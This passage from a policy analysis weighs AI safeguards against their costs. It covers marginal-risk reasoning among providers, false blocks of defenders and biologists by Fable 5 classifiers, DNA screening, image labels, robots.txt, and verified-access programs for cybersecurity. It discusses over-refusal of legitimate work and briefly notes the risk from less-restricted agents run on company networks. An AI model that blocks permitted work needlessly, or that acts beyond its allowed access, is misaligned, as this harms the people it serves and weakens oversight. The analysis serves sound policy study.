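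The framework helps estimate what attackers gain from a model, the A side of the formula. It doesn't weigh this against what defenders gain, so Kapoor and colleagues say it can't settle release decisions. In their cyber analysis, they also assume that defenders will continue to have better access to the most advanced tools, but false blocks make this less likely.

Some AI companies use marginal risk to decide how strong their safeguards should be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk in relation to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully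 increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

Williams and colleagues argue that total misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the competitor's model and could switch to it easily (in the formula, m would have to be close to 1). Attackers would also have to gain nothing from using both models together. If one model is better at finding flaws and the other at exploiting them, removing a safeguard can add harm even if the two are equally good overall. Companies would also need to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, which is hard to judge from outside.

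Even a provider that gets these estimates right can overlook how its decision affects other providers' safeguards. Suppose three providers offer equally good hosted models with the safeguard from the example, each facing its own 100 units of attack harm, and the best unrestricted substitute has a quality of 0.6. Each safeguard reduces risk by 20.4 units, or 61.2 in total. If one provider drops its safeguard, the other two providers' blocked users can switch to its model, a substitute with a quality of 1. The two remaining safeguards now raise risk by 6 units each, which gives those providers reason to drop theirs too. If they do, the whole reduction of 61.2 units is lost. The first provider would have counted a loss of only 20.4 units if it had considered only its own users.

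*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of an even worse version, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The second comparison can hide a gradual build-up of risk.

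The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole approach. It argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each should account for roughly a tenth to a third of the total risk. A commenter replied that one developer's contribution can be small even when the total is enormous. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whoever builds one first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points to a risk that was already unacceptable.

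Marginal risk is therefore useful for deciding what one provider should do while the others' choices stay fixed, but it is a poor way to decide how much risk to allow across the whole industry. Each provider's choice changes the substitutes available to the other providers' users.

### Why a provider may block too much or too little

Economists studied a similar problem with locks and burglar alarms long before AI. Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, discussed how one potential victim's reasons for preventing crime can differ from those of victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, developed a more detailed model with three effects.

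Visible window bars may send a thief to another house, which Shavell calls diversion. A hidden safe only reduces what a thief can take once inside. If every household buys a safe, burglary pays less, which deters thieves. But a household deciding alone ignores this deterrence, because one safe hardly changes what thieves can earn. Households therefore buy fewer hidden protections than they would if they decided together. They may also buy too few visible ones, or they may buy too many, because diversion benefits the buyer at the neighbors' expense.

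A provider that cares only about misuse of its own service will credit the safeguard in the example with preventing 90 units of harm. If attackers have an equally good substitute, the safeguard prevents only 9, because most of the attacks continue elsewhere. The provider also bears little of the harm when a false block leaves someone else's software unrepaired. Both factors encourage it to block too much.

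Other incentives push the opposite way. False blocks annoy paying customers, and a provider doesn't bear most of the damage that attackers do with its model. Commey makes a similar point about releasing weights. A developer that earns money from controlled access may restrict a model more than is good for society, while one that profits from wide adoption may release it too freely. The theory doesn't predict which error will be more common, but because incentives can lead to either, a provider's own choice is weak evidence that a safeguard reduces total risk.

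Shavell's analysis fits cyberattacks imperfectly. It treats theft as a transfer from victim to thief, so the social cost consists of the precautions and the thieves' effort. But ransomware that shuts down a hospital destroys far more than the attacker gains. Shavell notes that someone who counted victims' losses instead of thieves' effort would adopt the goal that victims share, and that goal fits cyberattacks better.

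Displacing crime can still reduce harm. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that the people whom crime would hurt most tend to protect themselves most, so displacement can move crime to victims who suffer less. Similarly, if the most capable AI models have the strictest safeguards, attackers who switch models will usually get a weaker one. This benefit shrinks as s approaches 1.

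### Which quantities have been measured?

Researchers have some evidence about how well safeguards block attacks and how good substitutes are, but they know much less about how many people switch to them and how much harm defenders would prevent.

| Quantity | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| b (attack work blocked) | Classifier tests, such as Fable 5's 407 flags in 410 attempts | Results against real attackers who try to evade the classifiers |
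| f (defensive work blocked) | Rates for student requests, sessions and coding tests | The share of legitimate security work that current models block |
| s (quality of the substitute) | AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, and tests of single tasks | How much less harm attackers do with the substitute |
| m (attack work that moves) | A few attackers' logs, and studies of other crimes | A representative sample of attackers whom a model refused |
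| n (defensive work that moves) | Single cases such as Hugging Face | How many blocked defenders switch, and how long it takes them |
| A (harm from attacks) | Models of attack scenarios | Damage traced to the use of a particular AI model |
| D (harm defenders would prevent) | Counts of flaws found and patched | The harm those patches prevented |

Work on A is further along than work on D. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk in scenarios such as ransomware against small companies, first without AI and then with all the attackers making full use of it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also estimates harm from AI-enabled attacks, but sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero. That may be reasonable for deciding when a model becomes dangerous, but it can't show whether a safeguard does more harm than good, because if D is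 zero, no safeguard can raise total risk in the formula.

Substitute quality also depends on who uses the substitute. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that a carefully designed system with human assistance found all nine target flaws, while an autonomous version found none. The assisted system took months of work and considerable expertise. A substitute could thus have a quality near 1 for a skilled team and near 0 for a beginner. The paper concludes that restrictions gain time, but less than people in the policy debate assume.

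The price of running a substitute is probably not a major obstacle. Commey cites AISI's estimates, based on advertised prices, that a long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures leave out hardware and staff. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run Kimi K3 privately, which a criminal group might rent but a small hospital would be unlikely to set up during an emergency. Costs like this could make m larger than n, but nobody has measured the difference.

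Small errors in these estimates can change the answer. In the example with s = 0.8, the safeguard reduces risk if it blocks 5% of defensive work but raises risk if it blocks more than 7%. The published block rates for Fable 5 differ from each other by much more than two percentage points, and none is specific to defensive work.

Commey notes that measuring how often refusals affect incident response, and what difference a substitute makes, would require matched trials. Researchers could give comparable teams the same simulated break-in, some with a restricted hosted model, some with an unrestricted one and some with an open-weight substitute. They could then compare how quickly the teams found the stolen credentials and closed the attacker's way back in, which would directly estimate how much the blocks delay a response and how much of that delay a substitute avoids.

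## Does the answer change for biology, synthetic media and web crawling?

The answer changes, mainly because the possible harm differs so much. In biology, a provider can be right to block requests even when almost all of them are harmless, at least while attackers can't find an equally capable model elsewhere. Labels on AI-made images are a small burden on honest users, but they can lead viewers to trust unlabeled fakes. Robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from parts of their sites, mostly restricts the programs that obey it.

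### Fable 5's biology block

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was deliberate. The company knew many of the blocked questions would be harmless, but refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The effect was visible in outside tests by Artificial Analysis, where most of the recorded fallbacks were on science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

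On August 7, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier. It had rewritten its rules on which content is off limits, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

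If the new classifier still catches nearly all the dual-use research, then more than five in six of the original fallbacks were on questions that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the 85% figure only to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, and on that reading the share of such fallbacks is unknown. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so the update may have reduced protection.

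Anthropic gives two main reasons for its caution. The first is that biology is unusually dual use. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. The second is that Anthropic's assessments found Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, attackers have no good substitute for Fable 5 in the most dangerous work, so their switching to other tools hardly reduces the value of the block.

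### What researchers object to

The block keeps a useful tool from scientists. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company tested Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. Nearly half of its designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field.

Scientists can still use the fallback model, which may be good enough for some of this work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a later protein design test on which Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 without safeguards, so ordinary users might get worse results. With a gap this small, scientists would lose little on this task when Fable passes it to an Opus model, but the block would also withhold little from anyone else. The case for blocking therefore has to rest on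 tasks where the gap is larger.

Other researchers question the evidence of danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes how many tests of biological knowledge use multiple-choice questions, and how AI systems now score close to the maximum on most of them. Such tests can't distinguish between models that get nearly everything right, and answering questions is different from making an experiment work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* draws on tests closer to laboratory practice, including troubleshooting experiments and writing code to run lab machines. Scores on these tests have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next, even when refusals count as failures.

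Anthropic's assessment relies partly on experts' judgment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes the company for disclosing no independent evaluation of chemical and biological risks, although Anthropic gave outside groups a nearly final version of the model to test for other dangers. The reviewers worry that Anthropic may have underestimated the risk. A biologist whose work the classifier blocks could ask for the same independent evaluation, hoping to show that the risk is overstated.

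### Why rare catastrophes can justify many false blocks

Suppose answering an attacker's biology question adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm of answering the attacker is then $1 billion. If wrongly blocking a legitimate user costs that user $100, the provider should block the question even if only one in 10 million people who ask it is an attacker. In the earlier hacking example, the threshold was about one in 100.

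The weak point is the one-in-10,000 chance, which nobody has measured. If the real figure is one in 100 million, the expected harm falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to one in 1,000. Anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify blocking almost anything, so the estimate has to depend on how much the answer would improve an attacker's chances. An explanation of a cholesterol test adds practically nothing to them, so blocking it is a waste however bad a pandemic would be. This makes the August update easy to defend.

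Security teams also often have less time to act than biologists. A company responding to a break-in may have hours to replace stolen passwords, whereas a new drug takes years to reach patients. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that many obstacles to faster drug development are in policy and operations, which a better model wouldn't remove. A biologist limited to the second-best model for a few months will therefore often lose less than a security team that is refused help during an attack.

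But slow benefits can still be large. If a drug would save 12,000 lives a year, a one-month delay would mean 1,000 more deaths. And in an outbreak, biologists may need answers about a virus within days. Their work then resembles incident response, and that is when a classifier that blocks virology would do the most damage.

### If open-weight models catch up

Some specialized biology models are already open to everyone. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, 2026) describes using Claude to speed up more than 30 open-source models that predict or design biological molecules. They now run about four times as fast on average, and Anthropic is publishing the code. This makes research affordable for more laboratories, since Anthropic's earlier protein work had used up to $10,000 of computing per target, but it also makes the models cheaper to run for people who intend harm.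 These models handle particular steps and can't plan a whole project or explain why an experiment failed, so they only partly replace a general model like Fable 5.

An open-weight model that matched Fable 5 across biology would be a much bigger change, but the block could still be worthwhile. In the $1 billion example, suppose 99% of dangerous users could get equally good help elsewhere and no legitimate user could. The threshold would rise from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, which is still very low. Blocking the most dangerous requests could be justified even if it stopped only the few dangerous users who lack the skill or equipment to run the open model.

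However, if attackers could use such a model freely, scientists would also have more reason to develop vaccines, tests and treatments quickly. A provider that still blocked all virology would delay that work while stopping fewer attacks. It would make sense to give qualified researchers access before an open-weight model catches up, because vetting them takes time.

Anthropic has begun to do this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Approved professionals get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer limits on biology, while the other safeguards stay on. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, the program had enrolled its first participants, but only some US organizations could use the model. By November, life scientists could apply for advanced capabilities,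 and the newer Mythos 5.2 was available to those who had passed vetting. Professional researchers went about three months after Fable 5's launch without a regular way to use its full biology abilities, and those outside the United States waited longer.

### Screening DNA orders

An attacker who gets help from a model still needs physical materials. Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies that synthesize it, and these companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer used Fable 5, an altered open-weight model or no AI at all, so they are a useful complement to classifiers, which cover only one provider's users.

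Many large companies already screen orders voluntarily, but no general US law requires the others to do so. Voluntary screening has the same weakness as a safeguard on a single AI model, because customers who want to avoid it can look for another supplier. Companies that screen also have to pay for the checks and may lose customers who find them tedious.

On January 29, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would make screening mandatory. The Commerce Department would have to write the rules within a year of the bill becoming law. According to BillTrack50, the rules would cover companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA and makers of the machines that produce it. These companies would have to screen for dangerous sequences, verify customers' identities and confirm that customers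 have a legitimate purpose. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, auditors would check compliance, and fines could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organization.

The bill has support from people who usually focus on different problems. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, endorsed it as a way to reduce risk in the near term. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, from the Washington think tank AEI, makes an economic case for it and notes that it would cover every provider that sells to American customers. The bill would not cover providers that sell only in other countries. A second bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop technical standards for screening.

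Despite their support, neither bill has made screening a legal duty. In July, PolicyRisk still listed the Cotton–Klobuchar bill as only introduced. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed in December 2026, the rules might not be ready until the end of 2027.

A false alarm in DNA screening is also easier to correct than one from a classifier. The company can call the customer's institution, ask what the order is for and ship it a few days later. Universal screening could therefore cover more attackers than any one model's safeguards while requiring only some paperwork from most researchers.

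### Labels on AI-made images

Companies mark AI-made images in two main ways. They can attach metadata that records which tool made the file, usually in a format developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. They can also add a watermark, a pattern in the image itself that people don't notice but software can detect. Metadata is easier to lose because someone can remove it by accident or on purpose.

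*The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes labeling as part of a bargain in which regulators leave developers fairly free to build these tools if developers help people recognize the results. The European Union's AI Act makes labeling a legal duty, which was due to apply from August 2026, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025).

The major developers already mark their images to some extent. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* listed C2PA metadata but no watermark for OpenAI's images, while Google used its own watermark, SynthID. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* announced that the company would also add SynthID. As The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* (2026) points out, these measures do nothing about images from less scrupulous sources.

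Labels often fail even on images from cooperating companies. In October 2025, journalists at Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. The platforms labeled 169, about a third, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

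| Platform | Share of AI content labeled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some failures came from the tools. Meta didn't appear to add C2PA metadata to images from its own website, although it helps run the coalition. Labeling worked much better when the tool and the platform both used the standard properly. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled all the OpenAI content. The low overall rates thus seem to result more from how little effort companies put in than from any technical limit. But someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no marks, so these rates probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive images.

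Text is harder to label usefully. In July 2026, Anthropic and 190 other organizations signed the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, and Anthropic now adds an invisible watermark to text from models it released after August 2. Regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organizations can apply to use its detector, but the general public can't. A student's essay or a fake review may therefore contain a watermark that its reader can't detect.

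### Do people trust unlabeled images more?

Partial labeling could make deception easier if people take the absence of a label as a sign that an image is real. In psychology experiments, readers rated false headlines without a warning as somewhat more accurate when other false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings. The effect disappeared when some true headlines carried a label saying that fact-checkers had verified them. Those warnings marked claims as false, whereas an "AI-made" label doesn't indicate whether an image is misleading, so the effect on images could be weaker or stronger.

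Viewers could draw the wrong conclusion even if they reason sensibly. Suppose a feed contains 100 images, 20 of them made with AI tools. Fifteen of those 20 are harmless and come from tools that mark their output. The other five are meant to deceive and carry no mark. If the platform labels two thirds of the marked images, 10 images get a label and 90 don't.

| | Before labeling | Among the 90 unlabeled images |
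|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | 20% | 11% |
| AI-made and deceptive | 5% | 5.6% |

A viewer can correctly infer that an unlabeled image is less likely to be AI-made, but not that it is less likely to be a deliberate fake. Better labeling of images from cooperative tools strengthens the first inference without making the second correct. If the platform labeled all 15 marked images, only 6% of the remaining images would be AI-made, but all of those AI-made images would be deceptive.

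The labels still do some good, because they prevent honest mistakes about the 10 labeled images and put almost no burden on the people who made them. Whether they do more good than harm depends on how much trust viewers shift to unlabeled images. This problem differs from displacement, because the five deceptive images were there before anyone introduced labels. Platforms could reduce the danger by also marking photographs with a verified origin, so that an unlabeled image would count as unknown.

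### Crawlers that ignore robots.txt

AI companies use programs called crawlers to copy web pages, either to train models or to answer users' questions. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should avoid. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, points out that crawlers can ignore the file. Zyte found that 75.8% of the 11,100 most popular landing pages have one. Andrews reports in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that nearly 40% of the top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt.

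Many crawlers don't obey the instructions in a website's robots.txt file. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers changed these instructions on their institution's websites over 40 days and watched how 130 bots that identified themselves responded. The bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, collected figures for Europe in the first half of 2026. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* (2026) emphasizes the differences between agents, some of which reached forbidden pages on about half the sites that had named them, and others on fewer than 15%. TollBit could count only agents it could identify. Its figures would miss any crawler that posed as an ordinary visitor, so real compliance is probably lower.

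Whether partial compliance is useful depends on what the site owner wants. Suppose 10 equally active AI crawlers visit a site and six leave when asked. AI crawler traffic falls by 60%, which helps an owner worried about server costs. But an owner who wants to keep the text out of AI training gains much less, because the other four can still copy all of it, and each needs to do so only once.

The developers of the six obedient crawlers lose material that their competitors still get. Their users may get worse answers, and the site loses any visitors that those developers' products would have sent. Site owners seem to take this into account. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) found that sites block training-data crawlers more often than crawlers that fetch pages to answer questions. The number of rules that explicitly allow GPTBot, OpenAI's training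 crawler, tripled in a year, although it had been the most blocked AI crawler at the start of 2026.

Law can give robots.txt more force. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of data mining, but the opt-out must be machine-readable, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals* from IPTC, a standards body for news organizations. A company that ignores a valid opt-out may therefore be breaking the law. IPTC recommends 13 techniques for opting out. Large publishers can employ someone to set these up, while many individual artists don't know about robots.txt, or their hosting services limit their control over it.

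Owners can also use a firewall to refuse connections from crawlers. This works without the crawler's cooperation, but only if the firewall recognizes the crawler. A strict firewall will also block some human visitors and useful services, just as an AI classifier blocks some legitimate requests.

### How the cases compare

| Measure | Harm at stake | Alternatives for people who avoid it | Cost to legitimate users |
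|---|---|---|---|
| Biology classifiers | Possibly a pandemic | Few for the hardest work, if Anthropic is right | Researchers use a weaker model or wait for approval |
| DNA screening | Possibly a pandemic | Suppliers that don't screen | Usually identity checks and some delay |
| Labels on AI-made images | Fraud and deception | Many tools that add no marks | Almost none for creators; some viewers trust unlabeled fakes |
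| Robots.txt | Unwanted copying and server costs | Ignoring the file | Obedient crawlers lose data, and sites may lose visitors |

Good substitutes matter most in biology, because they could remove much of the protection while the safeguards continued to hinder scientists. Tools that don't mark images are already widespread, so labels can't keep deceivers from making fakes, and the labels' value depends mostly on how viewers interpret them. A crawler doesn't need a substitute, because it can ignore robots.txt. The file is unlikely to increase total copying, since the crawlers that ignore it would have visited anyway. It mainly gives them an advantage over competitors that obey it.

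Cybersecurity falls between biology and the other two cases. A typical cyberattack does far less harm than a pandemic, open-weight models are only months behind, and wrongly blocking a request can hurt a defender within hours. A provider that applied its biology thresholds to hacking requests would probably block too many of them, while its hacking thresholds would probably let through too many of the most dangerous biology requests.

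## Can verified access help defenders without helping attackers?

A classifier can use only the text of a request to estimate whether the sender is a defender. Under verified access, the provider checks users in advance and gives those who pass a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs for cybersecurity. The programs give professionals much more help than ordinary access does. But neither company has published how often approved users or people using stolen accounts cause harm, so it is hard to tell how well the programs keep attackers out.

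### What an identity check adds

Anyone can claim that a test is authorized, but a passport, a company registration and a record of past security work are harder to fake. Suppose one in 100 people who ask for help with exploits is an attacker. If 60% of defenders and 2% of attackers pass the provider's check, only about one in 3,000 approved users is an attacker.

In this example, the check also raises attackers' share of unapproved users from 1% to 2.4%, because most of the defenders have been approved. If the provider responded by tightening its ordinary safeguards, it would hurt the 40% of defenders who hadn't applied or couldn't qualify.

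Authorization is harder to check than identity. A certified penetration tester can still attack a company that never hired them, and providers mostly rely on users' own statements that they have permission to test a particular target. But an approved user has more to lose than an anonymous customer, because they have given their real name and a false statement can end their access, lose them clients or ruin their career.

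### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI announced its verified-access program in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and added tiers in April. Users who passed the strictest checks could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then giving only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview.

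Since August, the program has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. At launch, it removed the screening around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. Red is for authorized attacks on systems and research into exploits, and it includes models that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

OpenAI tested how often each option completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login.

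| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Red | 95.0% |

The 2.0% is for high-risk requests, so it doesn't mean that Blue refuses 98% of a defender's work. Asking which passwords an intruder accessed, for example, is ordinary incident response, and OpenAI gives no completion rate for that kind of request.

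The first two rows differ little, which suggests that trained refusals, not the screening, caused nearly all the blocking in this test. A penetration tester would therefore gain almost nothing from Blue, though an incident responder could gain a lot if the screening was the main obstacle. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio credits Blue with fixing the problem that Hugging Face's responders had. That is plausible, but Anthropic's models refused Hugging Face, and OpenAI hasn't reported how Blue handles logs like theirs.

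Blue also gives little extra help with OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI listed these rules in late November:

| Models | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
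| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals after a separate approval |

Only organizations can apply for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue has to choose between OpenAI's newest models and older ones that refuse less. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for the right people, and in OpenAI's coding app each user then has to switch it on. A team that has never practiced these steps could still run into refusals during an attack.

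### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Other organizations spent two months lobbying to join. By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

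The company's other program takes applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which replaced a single level of access in October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
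| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 with fewer cyber safeguards. OpenAI's Blue, by contrast, doesn't loosen the restrictions on GPT-6.2 for the same person. Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access and don't need a new review for current models.

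Approval doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. It also keeps data from approved users to look for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. This gives Anthropic a chance to detect an attacker who has passed the identity check.

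Neither company's checks address what an AI agent does after an approved person starts it. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misaligned models as well as from misuse. It encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review, run agents in isolated environments and specify which systems the agents may access. Goller notes that the customer's own infrastructure has to enforce such limits. A verification program that puts less-restricted agents on thousands of company networks could reduce misuse by outsiders and still lead to more accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

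### Small organizations and volunteers

Security firms can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized testing accreditation, recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw, or similar proof. A small firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Even a highly skilled tester who works alone and lacks the credentials can't meet these conditions.

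Volunteer maintainers have an easier route because they can apply as individuals for Defense Access or Blue. Defense Access suits them fairly well, since they mostly need to check and repair flaws in their own code. But Anthropic requires a paid plan and a government photo ID, which may put off maintainers who contribute under a pseudonym.

A hospital without a security team is unlikely to apply to either program, but it may get help from a company that has access. OpenAI lets firms including IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its cyber models into products and managed services, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports. Anthropic requires approved firms to get a separate approval before using their access for clients, and aims to decide in about a week. If the hospital's usual security firm doesn't have this second approval when an attack happens, using its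 special access on the hospital's logs would break Anthropic's terms.

These indirect routes could reach far more organizations than direct applications, but they add another company's fees and rules. There are no published figures on how many small organizations they have helped.

### Defenders outside the United States

Getting access can take a long time even for a public agency whose identity is not in doubt. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, by early June. Agence Europe reported that the two sides were still discussing secure access, and an ENISA source said that nothing was confirmed. Some later reports said that the US export order of June 12 cut ENISA off, but ENISA apparently did not have working access by then.

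The order added another government to the negotiations. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the EU's talks with the White House later that month. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA finally got Mythos 5 in September. ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI also gave it GPT-6 Astra. But ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, and an insider cited by Techzine said the UK's AI Security Institute didn't either.

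Anthropic has reasons to consider more than an applicant's honesty, since even an honest company may be unable to refuse its own government. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risks that a government could compel an organization to share its access and that capabilities could spread from firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. But people abroad maintain much of the software that Americans use, so excluding them can leave flaws unfixed in the United States.

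### Approval during an emergency

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved him or her that afternoon. This was in the program's early weeks, when it had one level of access and presumably fewer applicants.

The current two-day target for Defense Access is reasonable for someone planning ahead but slow for someone with an intruder already in their network. Access to Mythos through a cloud provider takes about five more business days. Anthropic doesn't list a faster track for applicants under attack, and OpenAI doesn't promise a decision time.

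Large companies with security teams will probably apply early and avoid most of this delay. The organizations that learn about these programs only after a break-in tend to have the fewest staff. Verified access could therefore widen the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organizations even while it helps defenders overall.

### Stolen accounts

A verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, because it has fewer safeguards and the provider already trusts its owner. The danger grows with the size of the program. If each approved user had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of having their account stolen, a program with 200 users would average one theft every five years, while one with 50,000 users would average 50 a year.

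Both companies have responded by requiring stronger logins. According to Yubico's *OpenAI's Advanced Account Security program*, individuals using OpenAI's most permissive models had to adopt phishing-resistant logins from June 1. OpenAI extended hardware security keys to every individual Daybreak account from September. These are small physical devices that a thief can't copy by tricking the owner into typing a password. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

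Anthropic currently makes users with Defense Access replace their API keys at least every seven days. A hacktivist used stolen keys for a month, so this limit is a real improvement, but a week is still long enough for a serious attack. The group that attacked about 30 AI companies needed roughly four days. From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant logins. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing connections.

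These rules make theft harder, but they also exclude some legitimate users, because small organizations may struggle to meet them. A maintainer can easily buy a hardware key, while a five-person testing firm may find it much harder to manage every device and restrict network traffic.

### The June 2026 export controls

Verified access makes defenders dependent on a few companies, which choose the users and can withdraw access. It is also a commercial product, so a provider's view of who deserves access may not match society's. Defenders can reduce their dependence on any one company by joining two programs, as ENISA has. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so a US government order could affect both.

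Anthropic received such an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026. The Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that day. Fable 5 returned 19 days later, on July 1.

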